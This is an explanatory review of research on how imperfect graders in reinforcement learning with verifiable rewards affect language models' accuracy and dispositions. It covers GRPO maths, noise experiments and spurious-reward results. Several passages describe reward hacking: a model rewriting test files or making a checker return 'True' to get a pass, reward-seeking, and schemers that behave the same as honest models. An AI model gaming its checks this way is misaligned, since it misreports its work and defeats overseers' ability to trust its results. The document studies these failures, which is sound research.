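# Flawed rewards in reinforcement learning: what survives in a model's scores and what changes in its dispositions

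## Two things a flawed reward can change

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Developers of large language models rely on it to improve performance in mathematics, programming and other fields where a computer can check the result. These checks pass some wrong work and fail some good work, and the model adapts to the mistaken scores along with the correct ones. Some researchers study whether a model still gets better at its tasks under such grading. Others study whether it learns to cheat, to pursue high scores for their own sake, or to behave badly in settings far from the training tasks.

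Suppose two models, A and B, each solve 60 of 100 problems on a programming test, but B also edits the test files whenever it can reach them. Both score 60 because the test runs in a sealed environment, where a model can only submit code and there are no test files to edit. In an ordinary software project, the tests sit in a folder beside the code. There, A produces 60 passes and 40 failures, while B produces 100 passes, even though at most 60 of its programs work.

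### From sampled answers to a changed model

Most of the experiments on flawed grading use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published recipe for training a language model after pre-training. In RLVR, a check called the verifier grades the model's answers, replacing the learned model of human preferences that earlier methods used. A verifier may compare a final answer with an answer key or run a program against a set of tests. Some verifiers are language models that judge the answer.

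*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) breaks one round of this training into four steps. First, the model samples a group of G answers to the same prompt. Second, the verifier gives each answer a reward, usually 1 or 0. Third, the algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group to compute a number called the advantage. Fourth, the algorithm updates the model's parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

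The comparison in the middle is the distinctive part of GRPO, group relative policy optimisation, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a cheaper alternative to training a second model to estimate how well an answer ought to do. For answer i with reward r_i, the advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose the prompt asks for a function that returns the largest even number in a list, and the model samples four answers. The table gives their rewards and advantages twice, once with the test file locked and once with the test file open to editing.

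| Answer | Reward, tests locked | Advantage | Reward, tests editable | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct function | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.00 |
| Function that returns the largest number, odd or even | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Function that crashes | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Wrong function, plus a line that rewrites the test file to report a pass | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +1.00 |

When the tests are locked, the mean reward is 0.25, the standard deviation is 0.43, and only the correct function is reinforced. When the tests can be edited, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. The edit is then reinforced as strongly as the correct function, which is reinforced less than before. If the verifier also rejected the correct function over a formatting detail, the edit would get +1.73 and the correct function −0.58.

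Three details of the algorithm affect what a model can learn from a flawed reward. The first is the division by the standard deviation, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out gives extra weight to prompts whose answers hardly vary in correctness. If only one answer in a group of G is rewarded, its advantage is √(G − 1), which is 1.73 for four answers and about 7.9 for 64, the group size in *DeepSeekMath*. The advantage is the same whether that answer solves the problem or rewrites the test file, and if the model cannot yet solve the problem, the rewarded answer is more likely to be one that rewrote the file.

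When every answer in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group. So once every sampled answer edits the tests, training no longer pushes the model towards editing or away from it.

The version of GRPO that grades only the final outcome gives every token of an answer (a token is a word or a fragment of one) the same advantage. Suppose a model notes that the problem looks too hard and that the test file is writable, then edits the file. If the edit is rewarded, the model becomes more likely to repeat the reasoning as well as the edit. This is one way that rewarding a trick could teach a model something broader than the trick, though experiments are needed to show whether it does in practice.

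In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of verifier error and noted that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong answers.

### How graders go wrong

The proxy reward is the one the verifier gives, and the true reward is the one the designers intended. In most real tasks, nobody can easily compute the true reward, so designers use a proxy. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built an environment where both can be computed exactly. The model gets a set of numbers and a target, and must write an arithmetic expression that reaches the target using each number once. It can edit both the file that holds the problem and the file that holds the code for checking the solution. The proxy reward is 1 if the checking code returns "True". The true reward is 1 only if the expression solves the original problem, and the model never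 sees that reward during training. Khalifa and colleagues count an attempt as reward hacking when the proxy reward is 1 and the true reward is 0.

That pair of values also defines a false positive, a wrong output that earns the reward. A false negative is a right output that earns nothing. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, give an everyday example of each. In the false negative, a rule-based checker with 1/3 in its key rejects 12/36. In the false positive, a language-model judge accepts a wrong answer because it opens with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step. Gupta and Joshi collect figures for MATH-500, a widely used set of mathematics problems, that show which error each type of checker makes more often: a rule-based checker produced 10.4 per cent false negatives and no false positives,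 while a language-model verifier produced 33.6 per cent false positives and 16.2 per cent false negatives. The answer key can also be wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, distinguish such annotation errors from errors in the checking program. A wrong key causes both kinds of error on the same question, because the checker rejects the right answer and rewards the wrong one that matches the key.

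The more important distinction for what a model learns is whether the model can cause the error. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines random noise as error that is independent of the prompt and the output, given whether the output is correct. Experimenters usually simulate it by flipping rewards with a fixed probability. A flip that rewards a strategy on one attempt doesn't help it on the next, so the model has nothing to repeat. Several groups have found that training can tolerate a good deal of such noise. A systematic error depends on the output itself. In one of the paper's set-ups, the verifier rewards any answer that contains a chosen word, right or wrong. The error rate then rises during training because the model learns to write the word. A repeatable way like this to get the reward without doing the task is called an exploit.

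Some errors fit neither description well. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied MBPP, a public set of beginners' Python problems with about three tests each. Those tests let through some wrong programs, and they let through the same ones every time, so the error is not random. By the definition in *Countdown-Code*, these programs would count as reward hacking, even though they look like honest attempts with a bug. This overlap matters little in *Countdown-Code* itself, because a model can hardly get the proxy reward for a wrong expression without tampering with a file. The count of reward hacking also leaves out cases where a model rewrites the checking code but happens to solve the problem, because the true reward is then 1.

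Systematic false negatives can change a model's behaviour even when the model doesn't cheat. When Egashira and colleagues made a verifier reject correct answers written in English, their models began answering in Chinese.

### Capability and disposition

Researchers in these experiments measure capability gain as the rise in success on tasks held out of training, scored by a trustworthy verifier. A disposition is what a model tends to do across situations when it has several options. Dispositions are awkward to measure because the test has to leave several options open, and a sealed programming test leaves only one.

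The usual measure is the hack rate, the share of attempts in which a model uses an exploit in a specified set of environments. It can change even when the success rate does not. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests language models that use tools, closing off exploits in the environments cut the hack rate from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, while task success stayed at about 83 per cent. Two sets of runs with the same success rate can therefore differ about eightfold in how often the model cheats. This result comes from changing the environments without retraining the models, so it does not show what training does.

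The effects of a flawed reward can persist even after a model's hack rate has fallen. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model with a hack rate of 0.40 was switched to a correct reward, and the rate fell to 0.03. When the experimenters restored the flawed reward after 80 steps, the model returned to a sustained rate of 0.25 in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps from its original starting point. The model may have kept an inclination to hack, or only a technique for doing so.

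The doubt about that result recurs throughout the research, because a flawed reward could teach at least three different things. The narrowest is a particular trick, which the model uses only where the familiar loophole exists. *Countdown-Code* shows how specific these tricks can be. One model, which had seen a few demonstrations of cheating before its reinforcement learning, hacked almost exclusively by making the checking code return "True". Another, which had seen none, always changed the target number to one it could reach.

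Reward-seeking is broader. On its alignment research blog, OpenAI uses the term for a model that represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model would look for new exploits in unfamiliar environments. It would also behave well wherever it expected good behaviour to be rewarded, which would make it hard to catch with an obvious test.

The broadest possible change is a bad character. A model that has learned to cheat on code may also deceive or sabotage in conversations where no reward is at stake. Researchers call this spread of bad behaviour from narrow training emergent misalignment. A model can become reward-seeking without it. According to Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, quoted in *RL creates split personas*, an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8 trained on a wide range of real hacks became strongly reward-seeking without becoming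 broadly misaligned.

Observers can tell these apart only by the model's behaviour and whatever reasoning it writes down. Behaviour is real evidence, since a model that edits test files in ten unfamiliar environments has probably learned more than one trick. But the advantage formula contains only rewards, so training acts on what a model does and not directly on why. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, bases its behavioral selection model of AI motivation on this point. In this model, training favours any pattern of thought whose resulting behaviour gets that pattern selected, and quite different patterns qualify. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes three families of them. Fitness-seekers want reward, or the influence over a deployed model that reward leads to. Schemers want that influence for the sake of some later goal. Kludges are bundles of habits that happened to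 be rewarded during training, such as hard-coding the expected test results or flattering the user. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* observes that all three motivate the same behaviour in their best-adapted forms.

This problem has already come up with OpenAI's o3. Some readers of its written reasoning concluded that it was only seeking reward on the current task, and found that reassuring. Someone replied in the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* that the correct reading is "we can't tell what it is". OpenAI's definition of reward-seeking leaves the same question open, because it covers both a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to protect some other aim.

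### The inference from accuracy to harmlessness

If a model's accuracy survives a noisy reward, it doesn't follow that the reward did no harm. Few researchers say outright that it does. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) come closest in their title, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, but their text is more careful. They measured how well models did on held-out programming problems under an error-free verifier, and they state that their controlled experiments do not model persistent blind spots in a verifier. Rad and colleagues summarise their own theory as "rate, not fate", meaning that noise changes how fast a model learns but not its final accuracy. Zhu and Kang dispute what they call the noise robustness hypothesis, but they also rely on accuracy, which they show falls.

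Steady accuracy shows that a flawed reward did no harm only if any harm would show in accuracy. Sometimes it would. Khalifa and colleagues found that hacking tended to displace real problem-solving, and that some models abandoned correct solutions as they took it up, so the damage would have lowered their scores on a clean test. The premise fails for model B, however. Let s be the share of problems a model solves honestly, and h the share of its failures that it covers up by editing the tests when it can. In an environment with editable tests, its score is s + (1 − s)h. On a sealed test, its score is s, whatever the value of h. Since s is 0.6 for both models, and only h differs (0 for model A and 1 for model B), adding more sealed problems would not reveal the difference between them.

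Zhang's experiment shows that a flawed reward can leave a model's score almost unchanged. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the leaky MBPP tests and, separately, on a far larger set of tests for the same problems. On held-out problems, the two versions finished 0.20 percentage points apart. Yet the leaky tests had inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, and close to half of the false positives were programs with real bugs. Zhang concludes, "A clean aggregate is not evidence of a clean reward." The experiment is not a case of hidden harm to the model's disposition, however. The share of rewarded wrong programs did not grow over 400 training steps, and the model already wrote the same kind of wrong program before training. Zhang therefore interprets the result as the tests rewarding existing mistakes, with no sign that the model learned to exploit them.

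A fall in accuracy is also weak evidence of a change in disposition. A model trained on a wrong answer key can lose several points on every benchmark without learning anything about cheating.

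## The view that training tolerates imperfect graders

A model can still learn to solve problems from a verifier that makes mistakes, as long as right answers earn more than wrong ones on average. If a verifier rejects 20 per cent of right answers and accepts 10 per cent of wrong ones, right answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.1, so over thousands of samples the model should shift towards right answers. In January 2026 Rad and colleagues formalised this in an equation for GRPO that predicts whether a noisy reward will improve a model or make it worse.

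### From error rates to the direction of learning

The prediction depends on a number called J, which statisticians know as Youden's index. It is the true-positive rate (TPR, the share of right answers that the verifier accepts) minus the false-positive rate (FPR, the share of wrong answers that it accepts). With FNR for the false-negative rate,

J = TPR − FPR = 1 − FNR − FPR

A perfect verifier has J = 1. A verifier that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has J = 0, and one that accepts wrong answers more often has a negative J. The verifier in the example has J = 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. The error rates that Gupta and Joshi collected for MATH-500 give a J of about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the language-model verifier.

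To derive the result, suppose the model answers a given prompt wrongly with probability w. Right answers earn an average reward of TPR and wrong answers earn FPR, a difference of J. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which leaves that difference unchanged, then divides by the rewards' standard deviation, σ. In a large group, right answers therefore have an average advantage J/σ higher than wrong answers do.

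The next step is to find how this gap changes the model. Training acts on the log-odds of a wrong answer, log(w/(1 − w)). Wrong answers come up with probability w, and each one moves the log-odds by (1 − w) times its advantage. Right answers come up with probability 1 − w, and each one moves the log-odds by −w times its advantage. Added together, these give an expected change of −w(1 − w)J/σ. A small change in the log-odds changes w itself by a further factor of w(1 − w). With η for the learning rate, the result is

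dw/dt = −η (J/σ) [w(1 − w)]²

Everything on the right except J is positive whenever the model gets the prompt sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so the sign of J determines the direction of change. If J is positive, wrong answers become rarer until they disappear. If J is 0, their frequency changes only through random drift. If J is negative, they become more common until they replace the right ones. Every verifier with a positive J therefore leads to the same end point, which is the reasoning behind "rate, not fate".

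If the model gets half its answers wrong, the verifier with J = 0.7 accepts 45 per cent of all the model's answers, σ is about 0.50, and the gap in advantage is 1.41. A perfect verifier would give a gap of 2.00, so the model learns at about 70 per cent of full speed. Rad and colleagues' rule of thumb is that training takes 1/J times as many steps, or about 1.4 times as many here and twice as many when J is 0.5. On this view, a developer can make up for a poor verifier by paying for more compute.

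However, the imperfect verifier slows training more as the model improves. If half the answers are wrong at the start, solving the equation for this verifier shows that the model needs 1.7 times as many steps as it would with a perfect verifier to get down to 10 per cent wrong, 3.3 times as many to reach 1 per cent, and about 9 times as many to reach 0.1 per cent. When nearly every answer is right, a perfect verifier gives nearly identical rewards, so σ is tiny and a rare wrong answer gets a large negative advantage. A verifier that rejects a fifth of right answers keeps σ near 0.4, and the wrong answer is hard to distinguish from the right ones that earned nothing. Rad and colleagues show that late in training the error shrinks in proportion to 1/t² if there are no false negatives, but only to 1/t if there are any.

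### What the equation assumes

The equation's most important assumption is that the verifier is equally likely to accept any wrong answer. Suppose instead that one kind of wrong answer makes up 5 per cent of wrong answers at the start, and that the verifier always accepts this kind but accepts only 5 per cent of the others. Its overall false-positive rate is still about 10 per cent, and J is still about 0.7. But the wrong answer it always accepts earns a reward of 1 every time, while right answers earn 0.8 on average, so training pushes the model towards that wrong answer. As that answer becomes more common, the false-positive rate rises and J falls towards −0.2.

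An exploit is an error of this kind, and measuring J before training does not predict it. Rad and colleagues allow error rates to change as the model changes, but they held the rates fixed in their experiments. When all wrong answers are equally likely to pass, their theory predicts that no single kind will dominate and that the remaining wrong answers will spread out evenly as they become rarer.

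The model must also answer the prompt correctly occasionally. If w is exactly 1, the equation gives no change, even with a perfect verifier, because the model produces no right answers to reinforce.

A less obvious assumption is that nothing keeps the model close to its starting point. Many training recipes add a KL penalty, which grows as the model's outputs become less like those of the original model. Rad and colleagues show that training then settles where the effects of the reward and the penalty balance. Noise weakens the effect of the reward, so the balance lies closer to the original model. With a KL penalty, noise therefore lowers the final accuracy as well as the speed of learning, so "rate, not fate" no longer holds.

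### A test on Python problems

Rad and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, using 10,239 Python problems for training and 594 for validation. They ran each program against a set of tests and then flipped the verdicts independently at chosen rates. They used no KL penalty. Each run lasted 1,410 steps, and they repeated each setting five times. Before training, the model solved 12.8 per cent of the validation problems on its first attempt.

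| J | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Solved after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% | −12.6 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |

The direction of change follows the sign of J, as predicted. Accuracy hardly moved at J = 0, although some models in other experiments have improved with purely random rewards. At J = −0.1, accuracy collapsed more than such a small negative value would suggest. Rad and colleagues suspect that a failing model writes longer answers, which hit the length limit and automatically score zero. This would add false negatives and lower J further.

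The evidence about final accuracy is weaker. At J = 0.7, the model made 73 per cent of the gain it made with perfect rewards. Learning at 70 per cent of full speed for a fixed number of steps would produce about that figure, but so could a permanently lower limit on accuracy. Because the runs stopped after two passes through the training data, Rad and colleagues "remain agnostic" about where accuracy would have settled. The claim about final accuracy therefore still depends on the equation, although the experiment supports the claim about learning speed.

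The two settings with J = 0.3 show that J alone does not determine the speed of learning. The model gained more when the errors were all false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this with their result about late training, but that result implies the opposite, since it makes learning faster when there are no false negatives. Their equation does explain the difference if applied to the start of training, when the model was wrong 87 per cent of the time. Right answers were rare then, so it mattered a great deal that only right answers were rewarded. If all the problems are treated as equally hard, the gap in advantage between right and wrong answers is 1.55 when the verifier never accepts a wrong answer and only 0.68 when it accepts 70 per cent of them.

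The International Conference on Machine Learning lists Rad and colleagues' work as a poster for 2026. Four of the five authors work for a company, Cognichip AI. The experiment measured only the share of problems solved on the first attempt. Because the flips were random, there was no exploit to learn, so a test for cheating would probably have found little.

### Flipping a whole group at once

Plesner and colleagues, some of whom work at the company Handshake AI, released a larger set of experiments in April 2026 and later revised their paper. They mainly trained Qwen3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on MBPP, where the reward is the share of a problem's tests that a program passes. They tried four noise structures and did the most runs with one that affects whole groups of programs. The model writes 16 programs each time a prompt comes up, and the experimenters reverse the test results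 for all 16 with probability p.

The algebra shows why a model can learn from this. Take the four answers from the earlier example with locked tests, where the correct function has an advantage of +1.73 and the three wrong ones have −0.58. Reversing the rewards changes 1, 0, 0, 0 into 0, 1, 1, 1. The mean goes from 0.25 to 0.75 and the standard deviation stays at 0.43, so the advantages become −1.73 and +0.58. In general, replacing every reward r with 1 − r reverses each answer's distance from the mean and leaves the spread unchanged, so an advantage of A becomes −A. The model gets A with probability 1 − p and −A with probability p, which gives an expected advantage of

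(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

At p = 0.2, the correct function has an expected advantage of +1.04 and the wrong ones have −0.35. These advantages are smaller, but they keep the same signs until p reaches 0.5. Both error rates equal p here, so 1 − 2p equals J.

The result holds less exactly in the experiments. The experimenters never reversed the −0.25 penalty for responses without code, so even at p = 0.5 the reward still trained the model to produce a program. The optimiser also rescales updates according to their recent size, so a signal 40 per cent weaker does not necessarily make the step 40 per cent smaller.

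The table shows scores for some of the noise rates, averaged over two late checkpoints (steps 239 and 259). Using the same checkpoints for every run avoids inflating the scores by picking each run's best one.

| Groups reversed | Runs | Average score | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 0.890 | – |
| 10% | 6 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 4 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
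| 30% | 4 | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 4 | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 4 | 0.355 | −53.5 (−107.3 to +0.3) |

The loss stays within 1 point through 20 per cent noise, reaches about 2 points at 30 per cent and then grows sharply. The runs at 50 per cent differed so much that the interval extends past the largest possible loss. At 40 per cent, the expected signal is a fifth of its normal strength, so the loss could come from slow learning that more steps would fix. Some runs improved after step 259, but the experiment was too short to show whether the noisy ones would have caught up.

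These small losses are less certain than they look. At 20 per cent noise, the interval includes a loss of nearly 3 points. It also covers only the variation between training runs, because every evaluation used the same 90 validation problems. One problem out of 90 is worth 1.1 points, more than the measured loss at 20 per cent. There is less evidence from other models. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, peaked between 0.643 and 0.678 with noise and at 0.658 without it, but each noisy setting was run only once.

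Reversing a whole group is also an unusual kind of mistake. The verdicts in a group are either all correct or all reversed, and the experimenters choose again at random the next time the prompt comes up. Real verifiers misjudge only some answers, and they tend to repeat their mistakes. Zhu and Kang base their rebuttal of the tolerance view on wrong answer keys, which repeat their errors in the same way.

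Plesner and colleagues tested more realistic errors by replacing the tests with language models that judged whether each program would pass. The trained model's score on the real tests peaked at 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, compared with 0.900 when the real tests were used for training. Both judges accepted more than 90 per cent of correct programs, but the smaller one accepted many more incorrect ones. The model trained with the smaller judge also earned much higher rewards during training than the other model, even though it solved fewer problems.

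The first version of the paper interpreted this as the model learning to exploit the judge's false positives. The revised version is more cautious, because there was only one training run with each judge and each judge graded a different model's programs. Neither version tests whether the model had learned a repeatable way to fool the judge.

Plesner and colleagues softened other claims too. They originally concluded that RLVR tolerates up to 15 per cent controlled noise with no significant loss, and that slight noise might help. They also advised developers to build verifiers that accept fewer wrong answers, even if they reject more right ones. The revision reports small average losses at higher noise rates, but states that these figures "do not establish a general tolerance threshold". It also drops the claim that noise might help, which had relied partly on a toy optimisation problem without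 a language model.

The advice about false positives failed for a mathematical reason. To vary the two error rates separately, the experimenters decided at random, for each group, whether to turn every pass into a fail and, independently, whether to turn every fail into a pass. If only one change happens, all the answers get the same reward (leaving aside the formatting penalty) and the model learns nothing. If both happen, the advantages reverse. With 20 per cent false negatives and 10 per cent false positives, the group keeps its true advantages 72 per cent of the time, loses them 26 per cent of the time and has them reversed 2 per cent of the time. The expected advantage is 0.7A, which is again J times A. Swapping the two error rates gives the same percentages, so the experiment could not have shown which kind of error does more damage.

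Besides task success, Plesner and colleagues measured the judges' accuracy and the length of the model's responses, which fell similarly with and without noise. Neither measure is evidence about the model's disposition.

### Correcting the reward when the error rates are known

If random errors only shrink the difference between right and wrong answers, someone who knows the error rates should be able to undo the damage. Cai and colleagues proposed two ways to do this in October 2025. Their backward correction replaces the observed reward r with

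(r − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR)

where the denominator is J. For the verifier with 10 per cent false positives and 20 per cent false negatives, an accepted answer now earns 1.29 and a rejected one −0.14. A right answer is accepted 80 per cent of the time, so it earns exactly 1 on average, and a wrong answer earns exactly 0. No individual verdict has become more reliable, but the average reward is what a perfect verifier would give.

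The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate (FNR). It gives an accepted answer a weight of FNR and a rejected answer a weight of FNR − 1, here 0.2 and −0.8. Right answers then have an average weight of 0, while wrong answers have an average weight of −0.7. On average, training makes wrong answers less likely without directly reinforcing right ones, so right answers become more likely as a result. Because this method does not divide by J, it is steadier when the error rates are uncertain. If a developer overestimates the rates as 20 and 30 per cent, for instance, the backward correction divides by 0.5 instead of 0.7 and exaggerates every reward.

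The backward correction subtracts a constant from every reward and divides the result by a positive number, so it cancels out when GRPO computes the advantages. Cai and colleagues therefore trained on the corrected values without dividing by the group's standard deviation. Their corrected runs differ from ordinary GRPO in both the correction and the reward scaling, so some of the improvement could come from the scaling.

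They tested both corrections on mathematics, with models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and six sets of competition and textbook problems. When they added artificial errors at the rates in the example, both corrections did better than uncorrected training and nearly as well as training on clean rewards.

Cai and colleagues' tests with real verifiers give the tolerance view some practical support. Training with an ordinary rule-based checker, whose errors are mostly false negatives, raised the average success rate of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 25.2 to 41.1 per cent without any correction. They then had a small language model recheck a random sample of the rejected answers, used the results to estimate the false-negative rate, and applied the forward correction, which brought the average to 43.1 per cent. They had no perfect verifier for comparison, so the remaining loss from grading errors is unknown.

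Using a language model directly as the judge worked much less well. The same model reached only 29.6 per cent, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct fell from 12.6 per cent before training to 8.7 per cent after it. All these figures are success rates on a single attempt. Cai and colleagues also report success within eight attempts, but neither measure gives the model an opportunity to cheat.

Their result that is hardest to reconcile with the theory comes from a test in which the verifier's errors depended on an answer's format. The verifier accepted 20 per cent of wrong answers in any format. It rejected 5 per cent of right answers in a standard format and 45 per cent of those in a riskier one, such as a decimal or an answer without the expected box around it. J is 0.75 for the first format and 0.35 for the second, so by Rad and colleagues' equation the model should have improved. But uncorrected training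 lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score from 20.3 to 17.6 per cent. Training with the corrections brought it to 31.2 and 31.9 per cent, even though they assume constant error rates.

The cause of that drop is unclear. The experimenters computed each flip from the problem and the text of the answer, so an identical answer always got the same verdict. Either this repetition or the difference between formats could have caused the drop. Cai and colleagues also show mathematically that when errors depend on an answer's style as well as its correctness, their corrections leave some bias. A positive J therefore did not guarantee improvement in this experiment, even on the mathematics the model was training to do.

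## The view that flawed labels still cost capability

Rad and colleagues' equation predicts that a model learns nothing from a verifier that rewards answers at random (J = 0) and gets worse with one that rewards only wrong answers (J below 0). Yet *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that both kinds of reward made a model much better at mathematics. *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reported that reversing 40 per cent of a model's rewards lowered its score by less than 4 points. Zhu and Kang wrote their March 2026 rebuttal specifically against these two results.

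### Gains from worthless rewards

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO for 300 steps, changing only the reward rule between runs. Before training, the model solved 49.4 per cent of MATH-500.

| What earned the reward | Change on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer, right or wrong | +27.1 |
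| The untrained model's most common answer, using only questions where it was wrong | +24.1 |
| A coin flip | +21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | +13.8 |

Other model families did not respond this way. OLMo2-7B improved clearly only with correct labels, and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct gained nothing from coin-flip rewards or wrong labels. Even for Qwen, the effect shrank on AIME 2025, whose competition problems were written after the model's training data ended. Rewards other than correct labels changed Qwen's score there by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

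Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to habits Qwen acquired in pre-training. Before any reinforcement learning, the model wrote Python code in 65 per cent of its answers, although it could not run the code. It got 60.9 per cent of those answers right, against 28.0 per cent of the others. Training with coin-flip rewards raised the share of answers containing code to 95.6 per cent. Across the rewards, questions on which the model switched from prose to code accounted for 58.3 per cent of the improvement. Without reinforcement learning, making the model begin its answers with a sentence about using Python raised its score to 64.4 per cent. The same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8 to 15.2 per cent.

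Random rewards favour no habit, so something else must have pushed the model towards code. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far one batch of answers can move the model. The algorithm divides each token's new probability by its probability when the model wrote the answer. Clipping removes pushes to raise the probability further once this ratio passes an upper limit, often 1.2, and pushes to lower it further once the ratio drops below a lower limit, often 0.8. With random rewards, the pushes cancel out while the ratio stays between the limits. Outside them, only the pushes back towards the old probability remain.

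Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reasoning or Memorization?* why clipping favors tokens that are already likely. A token with a probability of 0.5 can cross either limit, at 0.6 or at 0.4, so the corrections roughly balance. A token with a probability of 0.85 would have to reach an impossible 1.02 to cross the upper limit, so only the upward correction applies to it, and on average it becomes more likely. Random rewards therefore make the model more certain of whatever it already tended to write. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, they saw no reliable improvement, although scores in individual runs rose or fell by chance.

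This matters for disposition as well as for scores, because the coin-flip rewards changed how the model approached its tasks even though no strategy could earn more from them.

Shao and colleagues offer two guesses about why wrong labels could still help. Many of the labels may have been close to the correct answers, so the reward went to mostly sound reasoning. The reward may also have encouraged the model to state an answer that the checker could find, since it could not match any label otherwise.

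Lv and colleagues also attribute their result to pre-training. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, on mathematics problems with PPO, an algorithm related to GRPO that uses a second model to estimate the expected reward. Each reversal applied to all four answers to a question. The best MATH-500 score was 75.85 per cent with no rewards reversed and 72.02 per cent with 40 per cent reversed. Training collapsed at 50 per cent. Llama-3.1-8B did worse even with clean rewards, and its score fell to zero with 30 per cent reversed.

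They hypothesize that wrong answers often contain useful reasoning, so rewarding them does less harm than one would expect. To test this, they ignored the answers and rewarded the model only for using stock phrases from a list of 40, such as "We know that". Qwen's score peaked at 70.21 per cent, then declined as the model kept revisiting its own reasoning until it ran out of space. Flawed rewards did more harm on open-ended questions, which a learned reward model graded. A grader with 75 per cent accuracy gave results close to those of one with 85 per cent, but one with 65 per cent gave much worse results.

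### Low starting scores and remembered problems

Part of these gains comes from low starting scores. Lv and colleagues report that Qwen-2.5-7B began at 5 per cent on MATH-500, whereas Shao and colleagues measured the same model at 41.6 per cent with a different prompt. Much of the rise from 5 per cent was probably the model learning to present its answers in the expected form. The reversals reduced the gain from clean training by about a twentieth if the gain is measured from 5 per cent, and by about a ninth if it is measured from 41.6 per cent.

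Chandak, Goel and Prabhu made a similar objection to several papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*. They argue that if training improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the untrained model prompted with a few worked examples. Shao and colleagues themselves found that the untrained model's score is easy to raise. Their follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, describes a prompt unrelated to the task that raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 points without any training, nearly as much as training on coin-flip rewards did.

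The benchmark is also suspect. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6 per cent of cases and answered 53.6 per cent of the truncated problems correctly. The corresponding figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. Qwen completed none of the problems on a newer benchmark, so it had very likely seen MATH-500 in pre-training.

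Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen on these, coin-flip rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance. Wu and colleagues conclude that spurious rewards had mainly helped Qwen recall stored answers. But the new problems were also long sums rather than competition questions, and the correct reward gave partial credit for near misses, so familiarity may not explain the whole difference. Shao and colleagues also found that Qwen still solved familiar benchmark problems after the numbers were changed, which recall of a stored answer cannot explain.

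Later work has not settled which habit the random rewards bring out. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains to particular layers of the network and describes a switch from reasoning to memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes entropy, a measure of how varied the model's outputs are. In both accounts, the model gains little or no new mathematical ability.

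### Labels that were really wrong

Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the labels that *Spurious Rewards* treated as wrong and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checking program had failed to recognise the key's answer written in another form.

To clean the set, they had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem. They then compared the labels with these lists, first using a checking program and then using GPT-5 as a judge, and dropped every problem whose label matched. This removed 16.4 per cent of the set and left 12,769 problems. A hand check of 100 of the judge's decisions found no mistakes. Even so, if only 16.4 per cent of the labels had been correct, a sample of 20 would contain 8 or more correct labels only about 1 per cent of the time. A few correct labels may therefore have survived the cleaning,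 in which case the experiment understates the damage.

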